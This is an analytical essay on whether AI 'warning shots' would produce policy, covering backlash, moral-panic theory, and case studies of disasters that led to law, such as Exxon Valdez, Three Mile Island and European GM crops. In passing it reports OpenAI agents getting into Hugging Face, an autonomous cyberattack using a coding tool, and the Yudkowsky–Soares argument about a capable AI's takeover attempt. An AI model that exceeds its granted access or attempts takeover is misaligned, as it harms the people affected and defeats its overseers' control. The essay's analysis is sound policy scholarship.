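- unexpected, since an event that people fully predicted will not change their minds
- attributed to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible
- productive of backlash against further AI development, not enthusiasm for it
- met by an available response, meaning a well-formed and legitimate policy with well-placed advocates

An event can surprise people who already know what it would mean, so the demand for surprise doesn't contradict Elmore, who wants people to have that knowledge in advance. In the calculation above, the person whose estimate rose to 31% had put the overall chance of seeing such a report at only 26%.

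The researchers then judged several possible events by these criteria.

| Possible event | In its favour | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | May come too late; hard to trace to AI; invites more use of AI in medicine |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual; armed forces like the results |
| Armed robots used against people | Visceral, above all at home | Gradual; police and manufacturers may get the blame; robots spare soldiers |
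| Much better drone software | Could startle national security officials | May look like ordinary progress; invites investment |
| A cyberattack on vital infrastructure | Likely and visceral; AI's part fairly easy to detect | Widely predicted; invites more AI for defence |

Backlash is a problem in every row of the table, because each danger is also an argument for more AI to stay ahead of the enemy or the virus. Anthropic made this argument after attackers used its coding tool for a largely autonomous operation in 2025, saying that the abilities the attackers had misused were also crucial for defence.

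The researchers use past cyberattacks to examine what makes an event visceral. In 2015 attackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which took skill but made little lasting impression outside the security world. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but did not touch the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The researchers infer that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication. The location of the queues may also have mattered, since much of the audience they have in mind lives in the United States.

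Their overall verdict is that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one.

### The criterion they set aside

The researchers left the eighth criterion out of their analysis, so the table has no entries for it. They considered it largely independent of the properties of any particular event, though they acknowledged that turning a warning shot into policy may depend on it and that people working on AI governance could have a large effect on it.

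This is a reasonable choice for comparing events. If the same advocates are ready with the same bill after any event, they make both a cyberattack and a pandemic more likely to serve as a warning, and the ranking doesn't change. Analysts can also already say something about how hard it is to trace a virus, but guesses about which groups will be ready in 2029 would be much less reliable. Much work on policy responses also already existed.

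The omission matters more once the question is whether society will respond at all. Suppose an event has an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the other seven criteria. It meets all seven with a probability of 0.7⁷, or about 8%. If ten such events occur, the chance that at least one of them meets all seven is about 58%. This supports the trigger view, which does not depend on any particular accident being taken as a warning. The eighth criterion, that somebody has prepared a response, is shared by all ten events. If nobody has prepared one, all ten fail and the chance is zero. If there is a 70% chance that somebody has, the overall chance is about 40%. Preparation therefore improves the odds for every event, including events that nobody has thought of.

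The availability of a response probably also varies by event. After a disaster in a hospital, nurses' unions, patients' groups and malpractice lawyers could start work the next day. Few outsiders would be able to take up a failure in a classified command system. After a pandemic, the best-prepared advocates might be biosecurity specialists whose bills deal with laboratories. Who is ready probably affects some of the other criteria too, since someone has to argue that AI was at fault and that the remedy is less AI.

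The Option Space, a newsletter that examined when warning shots have led to international agreements, included these factors. The conditions it identifies for agreement include clear attribution, harm that crosses borders and governments with aligned interests. They also include established bodies that can convene countries and draft treaties quickly, and solutions ready to deploy. Like the 2026 researchers, it concludes that AI warning shots may not readily produce agreements, and it recommends building the institutions before a crisis.

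### Fear without understanding

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, doubted that a warning shot would help even if it alarmed people. He used the term for any event in which people believe AI has caused a great deal of destruction. He argued that good policy requires people to get many things right about a complicated problem, which often takes them years. A disaster might correct their level of fear but leave their other mistakes in place. If ten things had to be right and each had a one-in-ten chance of being right by luck, the chance of getting all ten right would be one in ten billion.

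Bensinger listed several ways frightened people could make matters worse. The countries that were already the most careful might pass the strictest rules, and so slow down the most cautious developers. Legislators acting in haste could pass bad rules that would be hard to repeal. AI researchers who resented the rules might turn against safety work, and other people might conclude that anything so powerful deserved more investment. A reader objected that a disaster, unlike a random shock, is specific and useful evidence about AI. Bensinger agreed that it wasn't random, but still expected its larger effects to be unpredictable.

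The arithmetic about ten lucky guesses is a reason not to expect good law from fear alone, but it applies less in a country where somebody already has a sound bill. Legislators who adopt an existing draft settle most of the ten questions at once, and whether they settle them correctly depends on who wrote it. Similarly, Lippmann's public did not have to understand a problem, only to support a party that did. Bensinger's worry about bad rules is therefore largely a worry about which party will have a bill ready.

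In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any survivable disaster will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people may draw conclusions only about that system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the danger was the wrong people having AI, and that the companies had to hurry to build a better defence. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could argue that a smarter one would have seen through the trick.

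People who blame AI for an incident may still learn little about how to make it safe. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

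Yudkowsky and Soares do describe one way a small disaster might still lead to a ban on superintelligence. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organized the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the United States responded partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could use an accident with a weak AI in the same way, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that people in governments would have to be prepared beforehand. The example is uncomfortable, since many would regard the invasion of Iraq as a warning against this kind of opportunism. It also counts heavily against L = f(S), because the attacks explain why the invasion became politically possible but not why the target was Iraq.

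### Whether anyone needs a disaster

One writer argues, more hopefully, that governments could act without a disaster. Politicians could wait for accidents such as Chernobyl before acting because their own lives were seldom at stake. Advanced AI could kill them along with everyone else, possibly without any earlier accident, so those who understand this should treat it like a possible war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. The writer thinks the main obstacle is that people are not paying attention, and that an open letter or a minor incident could change that.

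There was some evidence in September 2026 that a warning can work even when nobody has died. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had more than 110 million views on X and helped turn an obscure debate about the chance of human extinction into a question for lawmakers and investors. But the post followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, so it does not show that a warning works without earlier incidents.

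The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because American leaders who feared a German atomic bomb responded by building their own. After the war, both superpowers endorsed disarmament in principle but couldn't agree on the details. Tan's model predicts roughly this behavior for players who are sure their rival will go ahead. Politicians who fear for their own lives may take AI seriously and still not know whether to stop or speed up. Somebody still has to persuade them that stopping is possible, which took much longer with nuclear weapons than raising the alarm did.

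### Who reacted to ChatGPT, and when

Elmore believed ChatGPT had been a good warning shot because almost everyone knew computers couldn't talk like that. Its launch also gave researchers an unusually large record of how people interpret an AI event. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treated the launch as a focusing event, stretching the term to cover a planned product release that did no immediate harm. They collected 3.8 million tweets mentioning ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between November 30, 2022 and February 1, 2023.

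The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to label each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. In a sample of 500 tweets checked by hand, the model's labels matched the human ones 87% of the time. They also used the model to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. They then matched each occupation to an American database of the skills it requires, and each country to the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national culture. They used one statistical model to relate these skills and culture scores to a tweet's stance, and another to relate them to the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a user who had not yet tweeted about ChatGPT would do so.

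About 51% of the tweets were neutral, 31% positive and roughly 18% negative. People in occupations that demand more mathematics were more likely to be positive and less likely to be negative. People whose occupations demand more programming joined earlier, while those who write for a living joined later and were less positive. These differences were modest: each additional unit of writing skill reduced the odds of a positive tweet, compared with a neutral one, by about 10%, and each unit of programming skill raised the rate of joining by about 10%.

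Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier but were more negative, contrary to what the researchers had expected from earlier surveys. In countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty, positive tweets were rarer, but users did not join later. A culture's acceptance of hierarchy made no measurable difference.

One episode shows the occupational divide. On December 10, 2022, a user announced that he had published a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. The tweet spread widely, and writers, editors and art directors angrily objected, citing ethics, artistic integrity and the value of creative work. People who enjoyed testing the new tools could have seen the book as a harmless demonstration.

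Users who joined later were more critical, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion became more negative because new people entered it, rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. For example, if 10 of the first 100 speakers are negative and 30 of the next 100 are, the negative share of all speakers rises from 10% to 20% without anyone changing their opinion.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive. The regression compares the average stance of early and late joiners, but does not track whether individuals changed their minds. The study covers two months on one platform, the researchers could assign an occupation to only about 31% of users, and the associations may not be causal. The study also includes only people who said something, so it leaves out Lippmann's bystanders, who may have seen the launch and not cared.

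Still, the results are hard to fit into a formula that treats alarm as a single quantity. People interpreted the same launch largely according to interests they already had, and those with the most to lose from it joined the discussion later. A forecaster who saw only the average sentiment would know that it was getting worse, but not whether early users had become disillusioned or illustrators and writers had joined in. Disillusioned users might want a more reliable product, while illustrators and writers might want payment for the use of their work.

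## Describing opposition as backlash or moral panic

Calling the illustrators' and writers' objections to that children's book a backlash implies that they were a response to ChatGPT. Calling them a moral panic also implies that the response was out of proportion to the danger. Either description could be right, but somebody would have to check what caused the opposition and, for a moral panic, how big the danger is.

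### The theory of moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the alarm in Britain over clashes between groups of young people, the Mods and the Rockers. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) summarises his theory before applying it to AI. In its summary, a panic starts with an incident, often a minor one. Newspapers exaggerate it, and politicians and other public figures denounce the people they hold responsible, whom Cohen called folk devils. Experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities respond with surveillance, punishment or new laws, which often outlast the alarm. The theory resembles the trigger view, except that the size of the response depends more on newspapers and campaigners than on the severity of the incident.

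Two other sociologists, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, define a moral panic as a scare about a threat from folk devils, and they use "scare" to mean that the concern is out of proportion to the threat. The threat itself may be real. They accept that methamphetamine is a harmful drug, for example, but doubt that trying it once causes instant addiction, as many news reports claimed. David Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, calls their book the standard text. It gives five criteria:

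- concern: some event or reported conduct makes people anxious
- hostility: people treat those they blame as folk devils
- consensus: the reaction is broad and unified
- disproportion: the alarm exceeds what a realistic view of the threat would support
- volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and may die down just as suddenly

A scare in the United States in the early twentieth century was close to a pure case of moral panic. Newspapers and novels described conspirators who kidnapped young white women and forced them into prostitution. In 1910 Congress passed the Mann Act, which made it a crime to help or entice women to cross state lines for prostitution. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody found a single such kidnapping while the scare lasted.

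Sociologists have three accounts of where moral panics start. In the grassroots account, ordinary people are already afraid, and politicians and the press follow them. In the elite account, powerful people stir up fear to distract from problems they would rather not discuss. In the interest-group account, panics come from groups such as churches, professions or the police, pursuing their own aims.

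The American scare about comic books has something of all three. In 1940 the writer Sterling North called on parents and teachers to band together against violent comics, apparently with little effect. In 1948 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a professional convention that comics caused juvenile delinquency, and the press took up the charge. Many parents disliked what their children were buying, the Catholic Church strongly opposed comics, and Senator Estes Kefauver took part in hearings on the subject. Some towns burned comics in public. North and Wertham made much the same complaint, so its content doesn't explain why only Wertham got wide attention. The two cases are not fully comparable, though, since comics sold far more copies by the early 1950s and had become more gruesome.

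### Recurring panics about technology

The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) describes a longer series of panics that includes comic books in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Others have since raised almost the same questions about television, video games and social media.

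Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, people begin to worry about a new technology, especially its effect on children. Politicians then gain attention by standing up to the industry, but leave it to scientists to find an answer. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start over. They first ask whether the new device harms children in general, and only later ask which children are harmed, which content is harmful, and whether troubled children simply use the device more. Before they finish, the public starts worrying about a newer technology.

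The cycle can lead to laws based on weak evidence, as when Wertham's work helped bring in restrictions on comics that did not end adolescent aggression. It can also delay useful laws, because politicians wait for research that arrives too late. Both could happen with children's use of chatbots, the part of the AI debate that best fits Orben's account. Her account is much less relevant to the exhaust from a data center's gas turbines.

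It is tempting to conclude that alarm about AI is probably mistaken because alarm about the radio was. But if people worry about nearly every new technology, their worry carries little information in either direction. Suppose one new technology in five does serious harm, and nine in ten of both the harmful and the harmless ones cause alarm. The chance that an alarming technology is harmful is then

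(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2,

the same as for any new technology. To learn more, one has to look at the technology itself.

An alarm that fades wasn't necessarily mistaken. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. They may have learned that it is harmless, or they may have got used to it. Orben cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, so much else depends on it that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. People might then stop complaining because they no longer expect to change anything.

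### The five criteria applied to AI

Polls show that AI meets the criterion of concern in the United States. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Gallup found that the share of Generation Z angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year.

Polls can also measure hostility. Among the subjects NBC asked about, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular than AI. It is less clear whether AI has folk devils. In the classic moral panics, these were people with little power, such as teenagers or immigrants, who could not easily answer back, whereas AI companies have lobbyists and large publicity budgets.

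A few people have gone beyond hostility to physical attacks. On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention acid-filled balloons thrown at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and vandalism at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

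Public disapproval of AI need not lead to violence, and a single attacker can act without widespread support. The headline on Nolan's article, which said that anti-AI sentiment was "starting to turn violent", implied that a firebombing was a stronger form of the disapproval measured in polls. Organized campaigns differ from both because they need the support of members, officials and judges, and violence alienates all three. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), an essay written for a forecasting contest, predicts a non-violent movement for a similar reason, arguing that activists would lose their moral standing if they used violence.

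Measuring consensus requires deciding how much agreement is enough. The 46% in the NBC poll is not a majority, though Luccioni and LaCroix cite recent polls in which most Americans oppose building more data centers. People agree even less about what the threat is. Protesters' placards show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Goode and Ben-Yehuda don't require national agreement, since they think most panics affect some parts of a society and leave others bewildered. On that reading, almost any determined minority could meet the criterion.

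Judging whether a reaction is disproportionate requires a judgment about the real size of the risk. In the kidnapping scare, investigators could look for victims, and they found none. Claims about water use can be checked in a similar way. Nolan reports that most data centers may use less water than some early estimates claimed, though some have harmed local supplies. The risk to jobs is harder to assess because economists disagree about how much of young graduates' trouble finding work is due to AI.

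Whether public concern about human extinction is proportionate depends on estimates of the risk, because there are no past cases to count. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a one in 100,000 chance amounts to 80,000. Someone who accepts the higher estimate will think the public remarkably calm, while someone who accepts the lower one may call it hysterical. Goode and Ben-Yehuda admit that different groups weigh the evidence about proportion differently.

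Waiting to see whether harm follows may not show whether a concern was exaggerated. One of their examples of exaggerated concern is the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because their programs could not handle the date. The failures were minor and scattered, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, some of them because people were alarmed. Observers who judge an alarm only by the harm that follows will mistake a warning that prevented harm for a panic.

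Testing for volatility requires repeated polls over a long period, including after the alarm. Nolan writes that broad anti-AI sentiment has been building for years, which doesn't look like a sudden eruption, although a nine-point rise in anger in one year is fairly quick. Nobody can yet say whether the anger will subside, and until it does, this criterion can't be used to distinguish a panic from a lasting grievance.

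### Alarm from inside the industry

Luccioni and LaCroix sympathize with many of AI's opponents but call the alarm over AI a moral panic. They begin with the word "AI", which can refer to a chatbot, a small program for detecting breast cancer in medical images, a data center or a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Someone who writes "Fuck AI" on a wall treats all of these as one thing. They think this helps AI companies, which also like to present AI as a single, increasingly independent force.

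They think the AI panic also differs from Cohen's model in who raises the alarm. They argue that the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from the executives, chief scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that the folk devil is an imaginary future version of those companies' own products. Someone who warns that a product could destroy civilization is also telling investors that it is powerful. If the government responds with licences and expensive compliance rules, large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Their argument is a version of the elite account of how panics start.

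Luccioni and LaCroix's most important claim is that talk of future catastrophe, such as whether an AI might one day escape human control, draws attention away from who owns the data, who uses up the water, who holds power over the technology and who profits from it. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the technology, when people could have judged it by the ordinary rules on product safety and corporate responsibility.

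The paper supports this with sociological theory and a list of alarming headlines, but does not measure anyone's attention. Some of its evidence counts against the claim. Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centers as one of the most bipartisan issues in the American elections of November 2026, and they list halts on construction in places from San Francisco to Thailand. This happened while warnings of extinction were common. The warnings may still have displaced other topics, because a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. But the number of people who care about AI isn't fixed, and someone who first hears about it through a story on extinction may later ask who owns it.

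The elite account also poorly fits some of the people who warn of catastrophe. PauseAI and MIRI want the companies to stop, so they are unlikely to be issuing warnings to promote the companies' products. Even when a company profits from a warning, its motive does not show whether the warning is true.

Luccioni and LaCroix apply the label to only some opponents. They instead describe halts on data centers, strikes and copyright lawsuits as a direct political reaction to real harms. Such campaigns also avoid the problem of defining "AI", because people can oppose a particular building or demand payment for a particular book without defining intelligence.

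### Backlash as an automatic brake

"Backlash" doesn't imply that the opposition is exaggerated, and some forecasters treat it as a regular part of how technology develops. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argued in April 2025 that very fast AI progress would slow itself down for three reasons. Companies that grow too quickly become less inventive, the computers that serve customers aren't available for research, and the public becomes hostile. Leicht expects this hostility to be much stronger when change is fast. He contrasts the sudden mechanization of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower mechanization of farming, which gave people time to move and find other work. He thinks that if a president ignored the anger, a rival candidate or a state government would take it up.

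Leicht gives no equation, but a simple one shows how such a brake could work. Let D be the pace AI would reach without any friction, and P the pace it actually reaches. If friction is equal to the pace, then P = D − P, so the pace is half of D, and doubling D still doubles it. To hold back a breakout, friction has to grow faster than the pace does. If it equals the square of the pace, then

P = D − P².

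Doubling D from 6 to 12 now raises the pace by only half, from 2 to 3.

In this model the public is still a reaction function, but it reacts to speed, even without an accident. The *AI 2027* team agreed that the effect was real but expected companies to escape it because of the secrecy and speed already described. In the equation, friction depends on the pace the public can see, which a company can keep close to zero.

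Leicht had anticipated this reply. He argued that AI developers would soon need investments equal to a sizable part of a large country's annual output, and that nobody would invest that much without seeing the technology used on a large scale. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long companies can raise money on private demonstrations. Safe Superintelligence's $30 billion valuation shows that investors will pay for a promise, but that figure is only about a tenth of one per cent of America's annual output, and a valuation isn't the amount investors have paid in. Leicht also conceded that his model might not persuade people who expect AI to speed up its own research dramatically.

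Both sides assume that the public responds mainly to AI products. Opponents of data centers act earlier, by resisting construction that would supply the computing power developers need for the next model. According to Nolan, local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. Keeping a model secret does not prevent such resistance, though a company may be able to build somewhere else.

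The 2023 contest essay argues that public opinion could slow AI development without legislation. If the public came to see AI research as evil, it says, researchers would leave for more respectable jobs, investors would withdraw and suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. The essay calls job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence "triggers", but predicts that the resulting movement would be sustained and well organized. Unemployed lawyers and engineers, for example, would have the time and perhaps the savings to build one. By early April 2026, public opinion had soured, but AI companies were still bringing in money, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion.

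### When the words fit, and what they cost

Some alarm about AI is misinformed. A resident who opposes a data center only because she has read an exaggerated figure for its water use might change her mind if somebody corrected it. Some alarm will probably also fade. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research showing that technologies from early portable cameras to drones went through "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them, and suggests that some worries about AI may go the same way. The term "moral panic" doesn't have to be an insult either. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* argues that panics are rational and routine, and that they exaggerate real threats. A forecaster predicting only how unpopular AI companies will be next month may find "backlash" a good summary.

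Calling opposition "backlash" or "moral panic" is a problem when people haven't first asked what the opponents want. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations complains, with some justification, that societal resistance is "consistently underexamined". It then describes that resistance as a possible "backlash that impedes beneficial applications". That description leaves out what the opponents would accept.

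Nolan writes that the industry's unpopularity is partly a "messaging problem". That may be true of people who know little about what AI can do. But hearing that AI speeds up the search for new drugs won't satisfy an illustrator who wants payment for the use of her work, or residents who want a say over water and noise. A company that responds to them only with better publicity could miss a settlement they would have accepted, or fail to notice that no settlement is possible.

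Forecasters can make a similar mistake if they call opposition a panic and then wait for it to pass. Organized opponents can keep working after newspapers stop covering the issue. Even a real panic can produce laws that outlast it, as the kidnapping scare did with the Mann Act, which is still in force.

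## How organized groups turn disasters into law

Even after an event frightens legislators, someone has to write a bill, find sponsors for it and hold a majority together until the vote. Political scientists have studied this process for about fifty years, mostly in the United States. Their work supports part of the trigger view, but it gives organized groups a much larger role than that view does.

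### Fading attention and policy windows

Anyone who wants a law after a disaster has limited time. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that Americans' sense of crisis follows a cycle of "heightening public interest and then increasing boredom with major issues" and seldom tracks real conditions. In the first of the cycle's five stages, a problem exists but most people ignore it. In the second, they discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, they realize what real progress would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, whether or not anyone has solved it.

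*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's theory, found that the activity of organizations, mainly government bodies, peaks when public concern is at its height or just afterwards. An agency founded at the height of the alarm still has a staff and a budget after the public has moved on, and critics of Downs have argued that such institutions can keep an issue alive.

The political scientist John Kingdon described what has to happen while attention lasts. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, divides policymaking into three streams that mostly run independently. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarize them:

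- problems, which officials notice through statistics, through reports on existing programmes or through a disaster
- policies, meaning the proposals that specialists have worked out
- politics, which includes the party balance, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood

A policy window opens when the streams meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call it an often fleeting opportunity, and somebody has to use it. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They spend time and money promoting a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the proposals most likely to succeed are thoroughly thought out, technically workable and easy to implement, and few people could produce one in the week after an accident.

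The formula L = f(S) contains only the first stream. The national mood is the part of politics closest to public alarm, but in Kingdon's theory it is what elected officials believe the public wants. It therefore depends partly on who visits their offices, writes to them and attends their meetings.

A rough calculation shows how preparation and severity might trade off. Suppose attention starts at a level S after an event and halves every three months, and legislators will vote on a bill only while attention is above 10. If drafting the bill and finding sponsors takes d months, the law passes only when

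S > 10 × 2^(d/3).

A group with a draft ready needs three months and can succeed after any event scoring more than 20, while a group starting from nothing needs 18 months and an event scoring more than 640. These numbers are invented, but any steady halving gives the same pattern. Doubling an event's severity gives a group only one more halving period, while preparation directly reduces the time it needs. Preparation is therefore more valuable than in Elmore's simple proportion between preparation and effect.

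In this calculation, the trigger view holds when a shock is big enough to make up for a lack of preparation. It would also hold if d were the same in every country and year, because S alone would then decide whether a law passed. But the calculation leaves out repeated events. DeLeo and colleagues cite research which finds that a single disaster tends not to open a window, and that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates. A second accident could also give more time to a group that had nearly run out of it.

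### Oil spills, reactors, earthquakes and hurricanes

*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) was the first comprehensive study of focusing events, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, harmful and fairly rare, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. This timing lets outsiders help define the problem, because officials and companies have had no chance to agree privately on what it is. The word "potential" avoids the circular definitions described earlier, since an event can meet every condition and still have no effect.

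Birkland used records of congressional hearings, which show who testified after a disaster and what they discussed, to distinguish a rise in attention from a change of subject. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilize. After an event, groups often try to expand or contain an issue, depending on what they want.

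Oil spills were the clearest case of an event leading to law. Congress had been considering bills on liability and cleanup since 1975, but they had stalled, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and the president signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. According to Birkland, outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock.

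This case supports both sides of the argument. Environmental groups, state officials and sympathetic legislators had kept the bills alive, which is why Congress could pass a long and technical law within 17 months. But they had already tried for fourteen years without success, so organization alone was not enough. The law dealt with tankers, cleanup and liability, and left the states free to impose stricter liability, because those were the issues people had been working on. Public concern about climate change was also growing at the time, but AI Impacts judges that growth to be mostly unrelated to the spill.

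Three Mile Island led to less concrete results. Birkland attributes this partly to the accident's intangible effects, with no oiled birds to photograph, and partly to a debate over nuclear power that was already highly polarized.

Earthquakes and hurricanes can do far more damage than an oil spill, but their politics are different. To explain why, Birkland used Peter May's distinction between policies with publics and policies without them, which May, a political scientist, had drawn in *Reconsidering Policy Design* (1991). May treats these as two ends of a continuum. At one end, organized groups care enough about a subject to fight over it, and at the other, hardly anyone does except specialists and the officials responsible. May argues that the conflict at one end and the neglect at the other create different difficulties for designing a policy, carrying it out and learning from the results.

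Few people organize against hurricanes. Survivors want help to rebuild, and their representatives want to deliver it, so debate after a hurricane tends to centre on relief. Earthquakes had at least a professional community of seismologists and engineers, who helped to persuade Congress to set up a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards in 1977. Oil spills had a public in May's sense, because environmental groups, fishing communities, oil companies and shippers all expected to gain or lose from the rules.

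Blame probably explains part of the difference between the *Exxon Valdez* spill and hurricanes. A defender of L = f(S) could point out that the ship had a captain and an owner to blame, while hurricanes are familiar and nobody's fault. But blame affects policy more when somebody pursues it, and after hurricanes there were few groups like those that pursued it in Alaska.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

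Organized opposition to nuclear power in the United States was already about a decade old when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Scientists in Massachusetts founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969, and it soon disputed the government's assurances about emergency cooling. In 1971 opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a court ruling that forced regulators to weigh the environmental effects of each new plant. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader brought local groups together at a national conference in 1974. In 1977 police arrested about 1,400 people who had occupied a building site at Seabrook, New Hampshire.

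The movement had also changed the law without an accident to prompt the change. In June 1976, Californians voted about two to one against a measure that would have severely restricted nuclear plants. But the legislature had just passed a milder law, which barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

American utilities' reactor orders collapsed over the same years, from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, so the accident can't have caused the collapse. The utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1975 onwards.

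Economic conditions would have led utilities to cancel many plants even without protests. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs rose. Opponents did make plants slower and more expensive to build through lawsuits, licensing hearings and demands for stricter rules, but it isn't possible to neatly separate their effect from that of the economy. The fall in orders is therefore fairly weak evidence that protest caused it, though it is good evidence against the usual story about the accident.

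Three Mile Island brought the anti-nuclear movement recruits and attention. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a covered-up reactor fault, had opened twelve days earlier, so many Americans had just learned what a meltdown was. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, and regulators tightened their requirements for training and control rooms. In 1980 they began requiring evacuation plans for the area around each plant.

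The way opponents used the evacuation rule probably mattered more than the rule itself. Long Island residents had been fighting a utility's plant at Shoreham since around 1970. In 1983 Suffolk County declared that nobody could safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in any plan. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially, and agreed in 1989 to close it. The accident led to the rule that gave the county its best means of blocking the plant, but the rule would only have added paperwork if the county had cooperated. Most of the other plants in the country opened under the same rule.

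The number of reactors operating in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered years before. This fits Birkland's remark about polarization. By 1979 both sides had experts, allies in Congress and an explanation ready. Opponents could say that a reactor had melted, and the industry that the containment building had held and nobody had died. If a field already has two well-organized sides, an accident may give each new arguments without changing the balance much.

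The severity of a nuclear accident explains little about how governments respond, even when the accident is as bad as Chernobyl. Public opinion across Europe turned sharply against nuclear power after that accident in 1986. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and closed its plants, while France kept building them. Italian campaigners could force a national vote by collecting 500,000 signatures, but French campaigners could not. France also depended far more on nuclear power, so organization alone may not explain the difference.

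### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops are a harder case for the trigger view, because Europe stopped approving them even though nobody was known to have fallen ill from eating them. Environmental groups, at first mostly in West Germany and Denmark, began campaigning against genetic engineering in the 1980s. Denmark passed a law on gene technology in 1986. In 1990 the European Community adopted a directive that required companies to get approval before releasing a modified organism and gave member governments a vote on disputed applications to sell one.

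In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably infected people. That autumn the first American shipments of GM soybeans, mixed with ordinary ones, reached European ports, and Greenpeace protested at the docks. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly. AI Impacts lists both mad cow disease and the cloning among the events behind the growing opposition to GM crops, though neither had much to do with crops.

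Campaigners pressed governments and shops at the same time. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997, soon after the EU had approved it, and other countries followed with their own bans. Supermarkets began to drop GM ingredients under pressure from activists. After October 1998 the EU approved no new GM product for more than five years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. People call this moratorium *de facto* because no statute created it. The EU started approving imports again in 2004, although European farmers still grow very little GM food, so AI Impacts went too far when it wrote in 2023 that the moratorium "persists today".

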